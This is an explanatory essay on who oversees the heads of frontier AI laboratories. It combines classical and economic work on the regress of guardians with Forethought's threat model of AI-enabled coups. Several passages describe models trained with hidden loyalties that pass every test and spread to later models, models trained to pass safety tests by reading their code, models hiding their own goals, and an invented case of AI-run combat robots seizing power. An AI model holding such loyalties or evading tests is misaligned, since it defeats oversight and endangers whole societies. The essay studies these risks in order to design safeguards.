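# Who watches the top overseer? The regress of oversight and the heads of AI laboratories

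## What is the problem of guarding the guardians, and why does it arise at AI laboratories?

The old problem of who guards the guardians, also called the regress of oversight, is that each overseer needs an overseer, so the chain has no obvious end. It arises wherever one person holds power that others have reason to fear, in households, armies, companies and states. In the 2020s it has come up again over the heads of frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

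If the members of an organisation fear their chief, they might set a custodian above the chief, with the power to inspect the chief's conduct and, if necessary, dismiss the chief. But the custodian may be lazy or ambitious, or may take bribes, so someone has to watch the custodian, and the same doubts apply to whoever does that.

The famous wording of the problem comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman satire on marriage. Old friends advise a husband to lock the door and keep his wife indoors, and Juvenal replies, "who will ward the warders?" The wife, he adds, "begins with them". In a longer version of the passage, the guards accept sex in return for their silence, and cannot report an offence they have joined. Juvenal's complaint is therefore that the person under watch has more reason than anyone to corrupt the guards and will start with them, not just that guards can be weak or lazy.

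Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* took the opposite view. Socrates and Glaucon are discussing how to train the guardians, the class that will protect their imagined city. Socrates says that guardians must keep away from drink, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The remark is about drunkenness, not tyranny, and it depends on the meaning of the word, since a person who needs guarding is hardly a guardian. Still, it fits Socrates' plan to train the guardians' minds well and then leave the details of bodily discipline to them. On this view, the chain of oversight ends with the guardians' good character.

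In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) discussed the two passages together, treating Plato as the optimist and Juvenal as the pessimist. He also spelled out the regress that Juvenal only hints at. If the first guardians need a second level of guardians, the second level needs a third, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Giving each guardian several people to watch saves some labour, but the capacity to watch can still run out. Hurwicz thought that Juvenal had overstated the case. He observed that modern leaders plainly need oversight and get a great deal of it, and that the open question is how effective it can be.

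The later argument uses five terms. A *custodian* is any person or body with authority to watch, correct or remove someone else, such as an auditor with the right to examine a charity's accounts. An *apex insider* is the person or small group inside an organisation whom nobody else inside it can overrule, such as the sole owner who also manages a family firm. *Power to command* is authority to direct what another party does, and so to use that party's resources, as a general can by ordering a regiment to march. *Power to block* is authority to stop an action without being able to order a different one. The second signatory on a bank account has only power to block, because they can refuse to sign a cheque but cannot send the money elsewhere. A *mutual check* is an arrangement in which several parties can each block or expose the others and none stands above the rest, as when three business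 partners must all sign before money leaves their account.

### Why ordinary insider controls stop short of the chief

Organisations with something dangerous to protect already defend themselves against their own staff. They vet people before trusting them, give each employee access only to the systems the job requires, and use two-person rules for the riskiest actions so that nobody can proceed alone. Somebody runs each control by setting the vetting standard, granting the permissions or choosing the second person. The controls stop a dishonest clerk because the clerk cannot overrule the people who run them.

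The controls that restrain a clerk are weaker against the chief. The vetting office reports to the chief. An administrator can easily refuse a clerk who wants wider access, but may lose their job for refusing the chief. The chief can also choose the second person for the two-person rule and replace anyone who will not sign. The rules may stay on the books, but they rely on a trusted superior, and here the superior is the person they need to restrain.

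In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect AI companies to restrict their most dangerous models to fewer employees as capabilities grow. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored use on the grounds that it raises productivity or lowers legal risk, and employees would find it hard to refuse even if they wanted to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore call for security that holds against even the most senior people in the company.

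Some of the proposed measures depend more on the chief's goodwill than others. A company can log every use of a model that lacks the usual safeguards, but the log helps only if someone who can act without the chief's permission reads it. The company can require several people to review all the code that goes into a model, though the chief may be able to appoint the reviewers. It can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies in several safe places. The chief cannot secretly alter copies that outsiders hold, but the fingerprint can reveal only tampering that happens after training.

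Separating teams is another such measure. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson pointed out that the people who give a model its final behaviour could train it to pass the safety team's tests if they could read the code for those tests. He therefore wanted barriers between the teams. Such barriers stop a rogue team, but a chief with authority over both teams could order them removed.

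### How AI could free a leader from needing other people

The problem described so far applies to any powerful chief, and most company chiefs do not endanger a state. Forethought argues that AI changes this, starting from the observation that even dictators have relied on many other people. They need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy, and a workforce to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, stall or tell the press, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a check on every ruler.

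Davidson's account of military coups in the AXRP interview shows how far that dependence goes. He follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who holds that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled. They seize a radio station and announce victory, or they gather the senior officers, declare that all of them support the coup, and treat silence as consent. A minority of the army can win this way, but only because the majority goes along. Support can also fade later. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back, because it could not run the country without the people who had turned against it.

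Sufficiently capable AI could remove the need for these people. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A leader whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would no longer have to persuade humans to do it. The people below a leader have served as an informal last guardian in the regress, because they needed no office to withhold their labour. If AI replaces them, the job of checking the leader falls to whoever stands above or beside the leader.

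Forethought names three risk factors. All three depend on AI becoming much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also depend on governments, armies or companies using AI on a large scale.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, meaning that it is trained to follow that person's orders ahead of the law or anyone else's instructions. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, a laboratory builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to obey any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management prevails by arguing that limits would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, some of which could later make a coup possible. Because leaders have legitimate authority, it is hard to specify how far a system should obey them, and in a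 war or other emergency fewer people will examine the question.

The second is secret loyalty, where a system could behave in every test as if it served its users or the law while secretly working for someone else. This is a danger at a laboratory because one generation of models helps to build the next. A chief executive whose AI workforce already obeys only that executive could order it to build the same hidden loyalty into its successors, which would build it into theirs. Years later, an army might buy systems descended from these models. Testing at the point of purchase may be too late, and outside auditors may find nothing because their AI is weaker than the company's or because they have too little access to the model and its training data.

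The third is exclusive access to capabilities that would help in seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. Forethought expects access to narrow both among companies and within them. Rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, and one that automates its own research could pull far ahead. Staff within each company would lose access as models become more dangerous and as AI takes over their research, until perhaps only the senior leaders have full use of the best systems.

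A second invented case shows how these factors reinforce one another. An official named Reeves runs a single American government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him. He then consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and on its advice has a hidden loyalty to himself built into every later model. The armed forces adopt those models because no outside organisation can detect the loyalty. When Reeves quarrels with the president, combat robots running on those models surround the White House.

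### Doubts about the threat model

In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers have not staged coups, although they have long supplied armies with everything a coup would need. Davidson, who knew of no such case, answered that the manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and that several rival manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a market with one or two dominant AI companies would remove much of the second. He granted that companies have little record of staging coups, beyond cases such as the American fruit company that arranged one in a poor country, and he called a corporate coup more speculative than a coup by a head of state.

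The objection that other people could use their own AI to resist is strong if capable systems are spread widely. Forethought accepts this, since it recommends sharing access as a remedy. The objection fails if one group has exclusive access, because nobody else has comparable systems. Davidson argued that it also fails where a leader already controls the machines. Opponents may have excellent AI, but they cannot load it onto the army's robots, and their systems have no legal authority to run a government department.

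Davidson conceded that an AI's secret loyalties may be hard to hide. Stored copies of the model, records of its training data, curious employees, or a test invented five years later could expose the plot. He thought a company would find it very hard to get away with this using the AI of 2025, and that the risk of exposure might persist until late in the development of superhuman systems. This is less of a difficulty for a president, who can openly demand loyal systems and claim a legal right to them.

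Fear of the AI itself might also hold a plotter back. A model that can hide a loyalty to its maker might hide goals of its own as well. Filan imagined a company head who was only 95 per cent sure that the model had no such goals. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a machine. Davidson replied that the company could run tests that the model had never learned to pass, and that people deliberately trying to plant a loyalty would probably succeed before a model could learn to hide its own goals unaided. He accepted that a plotter would want to spread the AI through the army faster than rivals spread theirs, and that a company seriously worried about its model would hesitate to do so. But he expected companies to deploy widely in any case.

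Davidson himself also pointed out that real armed forces will combine hundreds of AI systems in complicated ways, rather than use identical robots running one model, and that contractors and security staff will be looking for flaws. A laboratory might therefore find it impossible to keep hidden control over the whole force. He left open whether it could, but this difficulty counts against the corporate version of the threat more than any of Filan's objections do.

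He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He thought some of the necessary steps were likely, including that a few companies will build superhuman AI and that their chiefs will want somewhat more influence. He gave perhaps 40 per cent each to two others, roughly that a leader would do something egregious and that the technical part would work. Multiplying those two gives 16 per cent before any further discount. He also wondered whether to add the chances of the company route and the presidential route, which would raise the total. The figure is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously, not as a measurement.

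The objection closest to the regress is that a leader bent on power could remove the safeguards. Forethought calls this a real risk and gives several replies. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people who would lose if a safeguard were removed may fight to keep it. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would take power if it were within reach but would not work for years to get it, so even removable safeguards would stop them. And since nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support strong protections now. Except for the argument about opportunists, these replies all depend on someone outside the leader's control who will resist, which again raises the question of who that is.

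### Who stands above a laboratory chief

On paper, several bodies oversee the head of an AI laboratory. The board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive. Some laboratories have another body above the board, such as Anthropic's trust, which has a say in choosing directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation. At other companies, founders hold enough votes to decide who sits on the board, so a founder who is also chief executive, as Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta, can choose his own overseers. Governments can constrain all of these from outside through laws, contracts and, as a last resort, force. In the AXRP interview, Davidson judged that in practice there were not many effective checks on these chief executives.

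## Does adding a higher authority lower the risk or only move it?

Whether adding a custodian above the chief lowers the risk depends on how likely the custodian is to abuse its position and what that position allows it to do. The following calculation shows how, using hypothetical numbers because nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI laboratory.

Suppose a chief abuses power with probability p = 0.10 over some period. A custodian abuses its own power with probability q = 0.10, so it is as trustworthy as the chief. An honest custodian stops an abusive chief with probability d = 0.9. These three events are independent. Without a custodian, the risk of abuse is 0.10.

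### A custodian with power to command

An abusive custodian with power to command can do whatever an abusive chief could. Abuse can now come about in two ways. Either the custodian is abusive, or the custodian is honest but fails to stop an abusive chief. The total risk is

q + (1 − q)p(1 − d) = 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109

The organisation is slightly worse off with the custodian than without one. The chief now accounts for only 0.009 of the risk and the custodian for the other 0.10, so nearly all of the risk has moved up one level.

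The first custodian raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.109, and by the same formula a second custodian above the first raises it to 0.1098. With more layers the total approaches q/(1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)), or about 0.110, where q is the chance that the top layer is itself abusive. The risk never falls below q, however many layers there are. The first custodian would lower the risk only if q were below pd/(1 − p(1 − d)), which is about 0.091 here.

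The same problem arises with tax inspectors. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra noted in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* that an inspector bargaining over a bribe must consider that someone might catch him and bargain with him in turn. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998), a discussion paper on income tax, proves that no number of audit layers will keep reports truthful in the long run if auditors' rewards depend on the evasion they detect, whereas rewards tied to the tax collected can keep them truthful.

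The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi shows how a guard's position can be a danger. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount that a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984 was followed by death threats, and officials posted extra security staff at her residence. The officer in charge of her security later said that the new arrangements aimed to stop an attack from outside. That October, two of her guards killed her, one a long-serving favourite and the other a recent addition. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it cannot show that they do more harm than good, but it does show that q is not negligible among people whose job is protection.

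The calculation holds q constant as custodians are added, which may be optimistic. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force in which hostile infiltrators become more likely as the force outgrows the capacity to supervise it. Security rose at first but fell before it reached the target, and managers who responded by hiring more guards made it worse. The data were invented, but the mechanism is plausible wherever an organisation adds overseers faster than it can vet them.

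### A custodian with power to block

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, compares extra guards to extra aircraft engines. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan explains that another engine may keep the plane flying when the rest fail, but may also catch fire and destroy the plane. A custodian with the power to command poses a similar risk, because it could order something harmful itself. That risk is absent if the custodian can only block other people's actions, though it may still fail to stop a harmful one.

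In the calculation, an abusive custodian with only power to block can do no more than let an abusive chief proceed. Harm therefore requires the chief to be abusive in every case, and the risk is

p[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)] = 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.019

This is less than a fifth of the risk with no custodian, although the custodian is no more honest than before. Giving the custodian power to command, rather than only to block, raises the risk by exactly q(1 − p), the chance that the custodian is abusive while the chief is not.

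*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor for AI laboratories similar to the Roman tribunes, whose veto let them stop public business without running it. The supervisor could halt actions on a short, published list and would not report to the chief executive. Three of the four authors build tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal.

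The result depends heavily on the custodian's independence. If the custodian sides with an abusive chief half the time, the risk rises from 0.019 to 0.055, and if the custodian always does so, it returns to 0.10. A chief can bring this about by bribing the custodian or, as with a two-person rule, by choosing or replacing them. Even then, a custodian who can only block the chief does not make the risk worse than having no custodian, but an abusive custodian who can give orders becomes a new ruler.

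Each added blocker also cuts the risk by about four-fifths if the blockers fail independently. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, observe that backups in engineering rarely fail independently, because the same outside loads act on all of them, though a backup generally still lowers the chance of failure. Blockers who share an employer, a friendship with the chief or a fear of falling behind a rival may likewise fail together.

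### The price of vetoes

People who can stop bad decisions will also stop some good ones. Suppose each blocker wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound decisions and any one blocker can stop a decision alone. Four blockers would then stop 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent, of sound decisions. The table compares this harm with the benefit, first for blockers who fail independently and then for blockers who all turn bad together but still miss things separately.

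| Blockers | Risk if they fail independently | Risk if they turn bad together | Sound decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.0036 | 0.0109 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0101 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 18.5% |

Each added blocker prevents far fewer abuses than the last, while the number of sound decisions blocked keeps growing. If p is the share of the chief's decisions that are abusive, then in the independent case the first blocker is worthwhile if an abuse does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a sound decision does good. That threshold rises to about 2.8 for the second blocker, 14 for the third and 69 for the fourth. Four independent vetoes could make sense for a decision that might let someone seize a state, but they would be a poor way to approve a budget. This is a reason to confine vetoes to a few very dangerous actions.

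Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general form of this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, people sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and the organisation's structure determines how those errors add up. Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) compares a hierarchy, where a project must pass two managers in turn, with an arrangement where either manager can approve it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. If managers reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones, letting either manager approve a project works better than requiring both to.

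Sah also finds that the number of committee members who should have to agree depends on the value of the proposals taken together. If accepting all of them would on balance do neither good nor harm, and members are as likely to accept a bad proposal as to reject a good one, a simple majority is best. Unanimity is best only if the proposals are poor and the committee is small.

For the four blockers, this suggests requiring two objections to stop a decision instead of giving each blocker a veto, so that fewer sound decisions are stopped. The four would then wrongly stop only about 1.4 per cent of sound decisions, and the risk of abuse would be about 0.0024. Both figures are lower than with a single blocker, provided that the four judge independently. The remaining drawback is the extra staff and time.

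The 5 per cent error rate may also be too low for a research organisation. Sah suspects that people are especially likely to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar. Two economics journals turned down Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options before one of them reversed its decision. If every journal had held a veto, the first refusal would have blocked the paper. Much of a frontier laboratory's work is similarly unfamiliar. Giving each specialist department a veto, as Sah says some companies do, can block too many good ideas.

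Delay is a separate problem, since each person who must consult another has to wait for an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think any rule removes the choice between stopping safe work and letting dangerous work through. Their draft rulebook would limit the damage with short emergency stops, which only an independent body could extend, and a right to a fast appeal.

### What the calculation leaves out

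A veto cannot stop a chief from doing harm by failing to act, for instance by refusing to repair weak security or to shut down a dangerous system that is already running. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents, which keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. They would give every agent an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. Keeping an agent running would then require a decision that someone with a veto could block. Expiry dates do not help with every failure to act, because some, such as a neglected repair, involve nothing that needs renewing.

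Blockers can also demand favours in return for their consent. In *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, Mishra and Mookherjee distinguish an inspector who takes a bribe to overlook an offence from one who threatens to overstate the offence unless bribed. A blocker who can refuse anything without giving reasons could make a threat of the second kind, refusing every proposal until the chief hires a friend or hands over a share of control. The power to block then becomes a partial power to command, which brings back some of the risk that limiting the overseer to blocking had removed. Requiring written reasons, allowing appeals and restricting the veto to a short list of actions all reduce the opportunity for such threats.

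The calculation also treats p as fixed, although a chief who expects someone to stop an abuse may never attempt it. If this deterrence halves p to 0.05, the risk falls to 0.0095 under a custodian who can block and to 0.1045 under one who can command. The second figure is still above the original 0.10, and even complete deterrence would leave the custodian's own risk of 0.10. Deterrence also requires a credible threat. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

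Any exact figure here would depend on the assumptions, as an argument about nuclear guards shows. Sagan assumed that each extra guard made every guard 15 percentage points less effective, because people slacken when they think others will do the job. In his model, a force of six was worthless. Bunn (2004), *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, assumed instead that each extra guard cut the remaining effectiveness by 15 per cent, and the collapse disappeared. Bunn noted that no public data could settle which assumption was right. He also pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor among twenty guards matters much less than one among five. Yellman (2006), *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise argued that an earlier article, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

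Whatever numbers go into the calculation, the risk under a chain of custodians with the power to command cannot fall below q, and a custodian who truly has only the power to block cannot make abuse more likely.

### The case for hierarchy

The discouraging result for power to command came from assuming that the custodian is as dangerous as the chief, which may well be false. A chief who runs a laboratory every day has the staff, the passwords, the technical knowledge and perhaps a personal stake in its success. A custodian who visits once a month, has no use for the models and leaves office after two years has fewer temptations and less opportunity. If q is 0.02 instead of 0.10, the risk under a custodian with power to command falls to about 0.030, less than a third of the risk without a custodian.

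A custodian who knows less will also catch less, so being too distant from the laboratory can cancel the advantage of being distant. If d drops to 0.5 at the same time, the risk is 0.069, which is still an improvement, but at that value of d the custodian helps only if q is below about 0.053.

With q at 0.02 and d at 0.9, power to block still gives the lower risk, about 0.012. The case for power to command therefore depends on abuses a veto cannot stop. Power to command becomes the better choice if these make up more than about a fifth of the chief's likely abuses and the custodian would catch them as readily as the rest. People who disagree about how much authority a custodian needs may be disagreeing about how much harm a chief can do by leaving things as they are.

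Hierarchy also has an advantage when there are many chiefs. Suppose five laboratories each have a chief with p = 0.10, and abuse by any one of them would be a disaster. The chance of at least one abuse is about 41 per cent. A single custodian with power to command all five, and with q back at 0.10, cuts this to about 14 per cent, because it adds only one potential abuser while checking the other five. If the custodian can only block, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. But whoever commands five laboratories can do more harm than the head of one. Sah argues that in governments, too, concentrating authority makes both very good and very bad results more likely, and that one bad dictator can damage a society for many years.

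A traditional argument for hierarchy is that a society with few top posts can fill them with great care. Sah cites the Chinese imperial examinations, which emperors at times supervised in person, and the small civil services through which Britain ruled its colonies. He accepts that selection by merit is better than bribery or nepotism, but notes that candidates learn to pass the test by paying for coaching, and that the test changes more slowly than the qualities a society needs. Sah was writing about ability. Honesty under temptation is probably harder to test, because candidates have every reason to appear honest until they are appointed.

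Other measures are meant to keep q low after the appointment. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests, money from a common fund instead of the supervised laboratory, and a waiting period before a supervisor could take a job there. They concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one". These measures suit a custodian that can block the laboratory but not command it. A custodian with power to command could use the laboratory's staff and systems to press for a longer term, more money or fuller access, and so remove the conditions that made it safe to appoint.

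## Can a chain of self-interested enforcers ever come to an end?

The calculation in the last section treated a custodian's honesty as a fixed probability. Economists who study the regress usually make the harsher assumption that every guardian will cheat whenever cheating benefits them. They ask whether rewards and penalties could make such people do their jobs without anyone honest at the top. Several have found arrangements that work in theory. These differ in what the guardians must be able to observe, whether they must expect to meet again, and whether they need someone they can trust to run the scheme.

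### How rules can lead selfish people to a good result

Implementation theory studies when a set of rules will produce its intended result even though everyone acts in their own interest. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, introduces the theory with an example. An authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants a fuel that each of them ranks first or second out of four. That fuel is oil if they care mostly about the present and gas if they care a great deal about the future. Alice and Bob know which case holds, but the authority does not.

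If the authority asked them and tossed a coin when their answers differed, it would pick the right fuel only half the time. Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so each would give whichever answer led to the one they prefer. Maskin instead has Alice choose a row of the following table while Bob chooses a column.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
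| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

When the present matters most, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas, so he chooses left whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she chooses top and they get oil. When the future matters, Alice prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal, so she chooses bottom whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he chooses right and they get gas. Each pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. The authority gets the right fuel in both cases, although it does not know which case holds and neither consumer cares about its goal. Economists call the rules that turn people's choices into an outcome a mechanism, and they say that this one implements the authority's goal.

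Maskin also proved that mechanisms of this kind can respond only to changes in what people want. If a guard's guilt does not change how the guard, the accuser or the judge ranks the possible verdicts, the choices that acquit an innocent guard are still an equilibrium when the guard is guilty. A scheme for selfish guardians therefore needs something more, such as evidence that only a real check would turn up.

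### The legal game and the true game

Maskin's table leaves out everything the rules forbid. Alice could bribe the clerk who records the choices, or the authority could announce gas and deliver coal. Hurwicz therefore distinguished the legal game, which contains only permitted moves, from the true game, which contains every move people could make. A person deciding whether to break a rule will compare the consequences of the illegal moves with those of the legal ones.

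Hurwicz disagreed with economists who hold that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no player can gain by departing from it alone. Their argument assumes that someone will carry out the result the rules prescribe. It also assumes that players consider only legal moves, but a player with no better legal move may still gain by breaking the rules.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that when the present matters most, gas is worth 10 to Alice and oil is worth 7. The legal equilibrium gives her oil, and no legal move would get her anything better. If the clerk will record gas for a bribe of 1, she gains 2 by cheating. An even chance of a fine of 5 would cost her 2.5 on average, which is enough to deter her. But somebody has to catch her, and once an inspector has done so, she would pay him almost 5 to stay silent, so someone must inspect him too.

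Hurwicz thought enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. He considered it too much to require this no matter what other people do, since a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else cheats. Implementation also takes more than enforcement. A public pension scheme, for example, needs legislation, money, and staff to determine who is entitled to what. Whether a rule can work also depends partly on the society, and Hurwicz gave Prohibition as an example of a law that the authorities never effectively enforced.

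### Hurwicz's ways out of the regress

Some devices enforce a rule without a guard. Spikes in a car park slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and some tribes in Washington state used to punish offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat. Hurwicz thought such devices were perhaps the least important of his answers to the regress. A device ends the regress only if the person it restrains cannot remove it. The head of an AI laboratory is usually in the position of the car park's owner, who can remove the spikes, rather than the driver, who cannot.

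Hurwicz put more weight on *intervenors*, his word for people who want to make lower guardians behave and have the means to do it, such as power, money, charisma or public respect. He thought such people were rare but real, pointing to judges who honestly try to apply the constitution, and said that well-run societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. This is the same answer as Glaucon's in the *Republic*, except that only a few people need good character. It leaves open how to recognise them before they have power.

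Voters can end the chain even if there are no intervenors. Suppose the police and their elected supervisors are corrupt. Citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to control the police. The voters oversee the supervisors but are also subject to the police, so they have a reason to care how the police behave. Hurwicz assumed free elections and an "aroused public".

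Voters must also find out what their officials have done, and they usually depend on other people for this. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, illustrated the difficulty with a drug test in sport. An athlete gives two blood samples. One agency tests the first, and if the result suggests doping, another agency tests the second. No evidence then remains that could contradict the second agency, so it can report whatever suits it. The first agency knows that the second report will not depend on the truth, so it gains nothing by testing honestly either. Strulovici proved that the same thing happens with a thousand samples, whatever the system of rewards, as long as each test uses up a sample and the investigators report in turn and do not care about the truth.

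Corruption cases often have this feature, because officials can destroy documents and intimidate witnesses. Strulovici mentions Richard Helms, the CIA director who in 1973 ordered the destruction of the records of a mind-control research programme. The result changes if investigators can examine the same evidence repeatedly, as mathematicians can recheck a proof. Rewarding investigators whose reports are confirmed by later findings, and penalising the others, can then keep selfish investigators honest. In an AI laboratory, outsiders could test a stored copy of a model any number of times, but a private order from the chief to an engineer may leave only one witness.

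Ambition can have a similar effect where officials do not face elections. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thought it reasonable to suppose they acted out of self-interest. But exposing corruption helps a career only if whoever decides promotions rewards it, and the supervisors in this agency had found it more profitable to share the bribes. Hurwicz claimed only that selfish officials can behave well.

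### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz proposed a circle of guards with no top overseer. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He said that this works if watching people makes them behave truthfully, but that condition assumes most of what he needs to show.

Suppose guard 1 steals 90 and offers each of the others 30 for their silence, while the reward for reporting a theft or a cover-up is 20. Guard 3 ought to report guard 2 for keeping quiet, but only guard 1, the thief, watches guard 3, so guard 3 takes the 30. Guard 2 foresees this and takes the 30 as well. When guard 1 is the culprit, the circle is a short chain with nobody above guard 3. The thief could not match a reward of more than 45 for both of the others, but someone outside the circle would have to pay that reward.

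Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that guards in a circle can collude, partly because each has some control over their own watcher. That control can include threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study anti-corruption schemes in which a suspect can credibly threaten to retaliate against likely whistleblowers. In the circle, guard 1 can retaliate through official means by accusing guard 3.

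Strulovici also examined a chain that never loops back. The first monitor can investigate a suspected crime, at a cost, or accuse the suspect without investigating. Another monitor checks each accusation, and so on. A monitor who discovers a false accusation can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe.

To see why this fails, suppose the fine for a false accusation is 10. The culprit will pay up to 10 for silence, so the reward for reporting must be at least 10. But that reward tempts the monitor to accuse without investigating. If an invented accusation leads to a fine only 95 per cent of the time, the fine must be at least 10.53 to remove the temptation. The next monitor's reward must then match that fine, and the following monitor's must be higher still, so rewards double about every 14 rounds.

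Real budgets are limited, so rewards for monitors cannot rise forever. Strulovici proved that if rewards are capped and investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing, no monitor on the chain investigates truthfully, because a failure far along the chain removes the incentives of everyone before it. He assumed that no monitor has any ethical motive and that each can make a deal with the next, so the proof does not cover a chain in which some monitors are honest. He also noted that having several monitors at each level might make collusion harder.

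### Paying guardians enough to stay honest

Another approach is to give guardians something valuable to lose, an idea that goes back at least to Gary Becker and George Stigler's 1974 article on the pay of law enforcers. Suppose an official can take a $500,000 bribe, with a one-in-four chance that investigators will find out. The leader promises a $2 million retirement bonus, which the official loses if caught. Taking the bribe then costs the official $500,000 on average, the same as the bribe itself, so any larger bonus makes honesty the better choice. Paying the same $2 million as an extra $200,000 a year for ten years would deter bribery less in the later years, because an official in the last year would have only $200,000 left to lose.

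Myerson (2009), in a lecture honouring Hurwicz, concluded that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing power, and that officials must be able to trust the leader to pay. In the example, the leader would save $2 million by falsely accusing the official of corruption just before the official retires. If the official sees an even chance of this, the expected cost of taking the bribe falls to $250,000, and the bribe becomes worthwhile. Doubling the bonus would restore the official's incentive, but it would also double what the leader gains by breaking the promise.

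The officials might hold the leader to the promise themselves. If the leader cheats one of them, the others will expect the same treatment and start taking bribes, which could cost the leader far more than $2 million. This works only if the others learn about the cheating and the leader still needs them. A laboratory chief whose AI systems had replaced most of the staff would need few people, so the threat would be weak. The reward for honesty can also become absurdly large. With a one-in-four chance of detection, it has to be worth four times the prize for cheating, even when that prize is control of a state.

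### Testing the monitor with secret instructions

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that makes monitors responsible for the quality of their own monitoring. Rahman's 2010 draft explains it with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

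The full version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working takes Friday 1 unit of effort, and monitoring takes Robinson 1 unit. With probability 0.8 the principal, who runs the scheme, tells Friday to work, and with probability 0.2 tells him to shirk. Robinson does not know which instruction Friday received. When the principal asks Robinson to monitor, Robinson earns 1.25 for correctly reporting that Friday worked, 5 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked, and nothing if his report does not match the instruction.

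If Robinson monitors, he earns 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of his effort. If he rests and always reports that Friday worked, he earns 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and if he always reports that Friday shirked, he earns 0.2 × 5 = 1. Guessing is therefore no better than monitoring, and if the principal raises both payments by a tenth, monitoring leaves Robinson with 1.2 and guessing with 1.1. Friday is paid only when Robinson checks him and confirms that he followed an instruction to work. That payment must be at least 4 if Robinson checks a quarter of the time, and at least 100 if he checks one time in a hundred.

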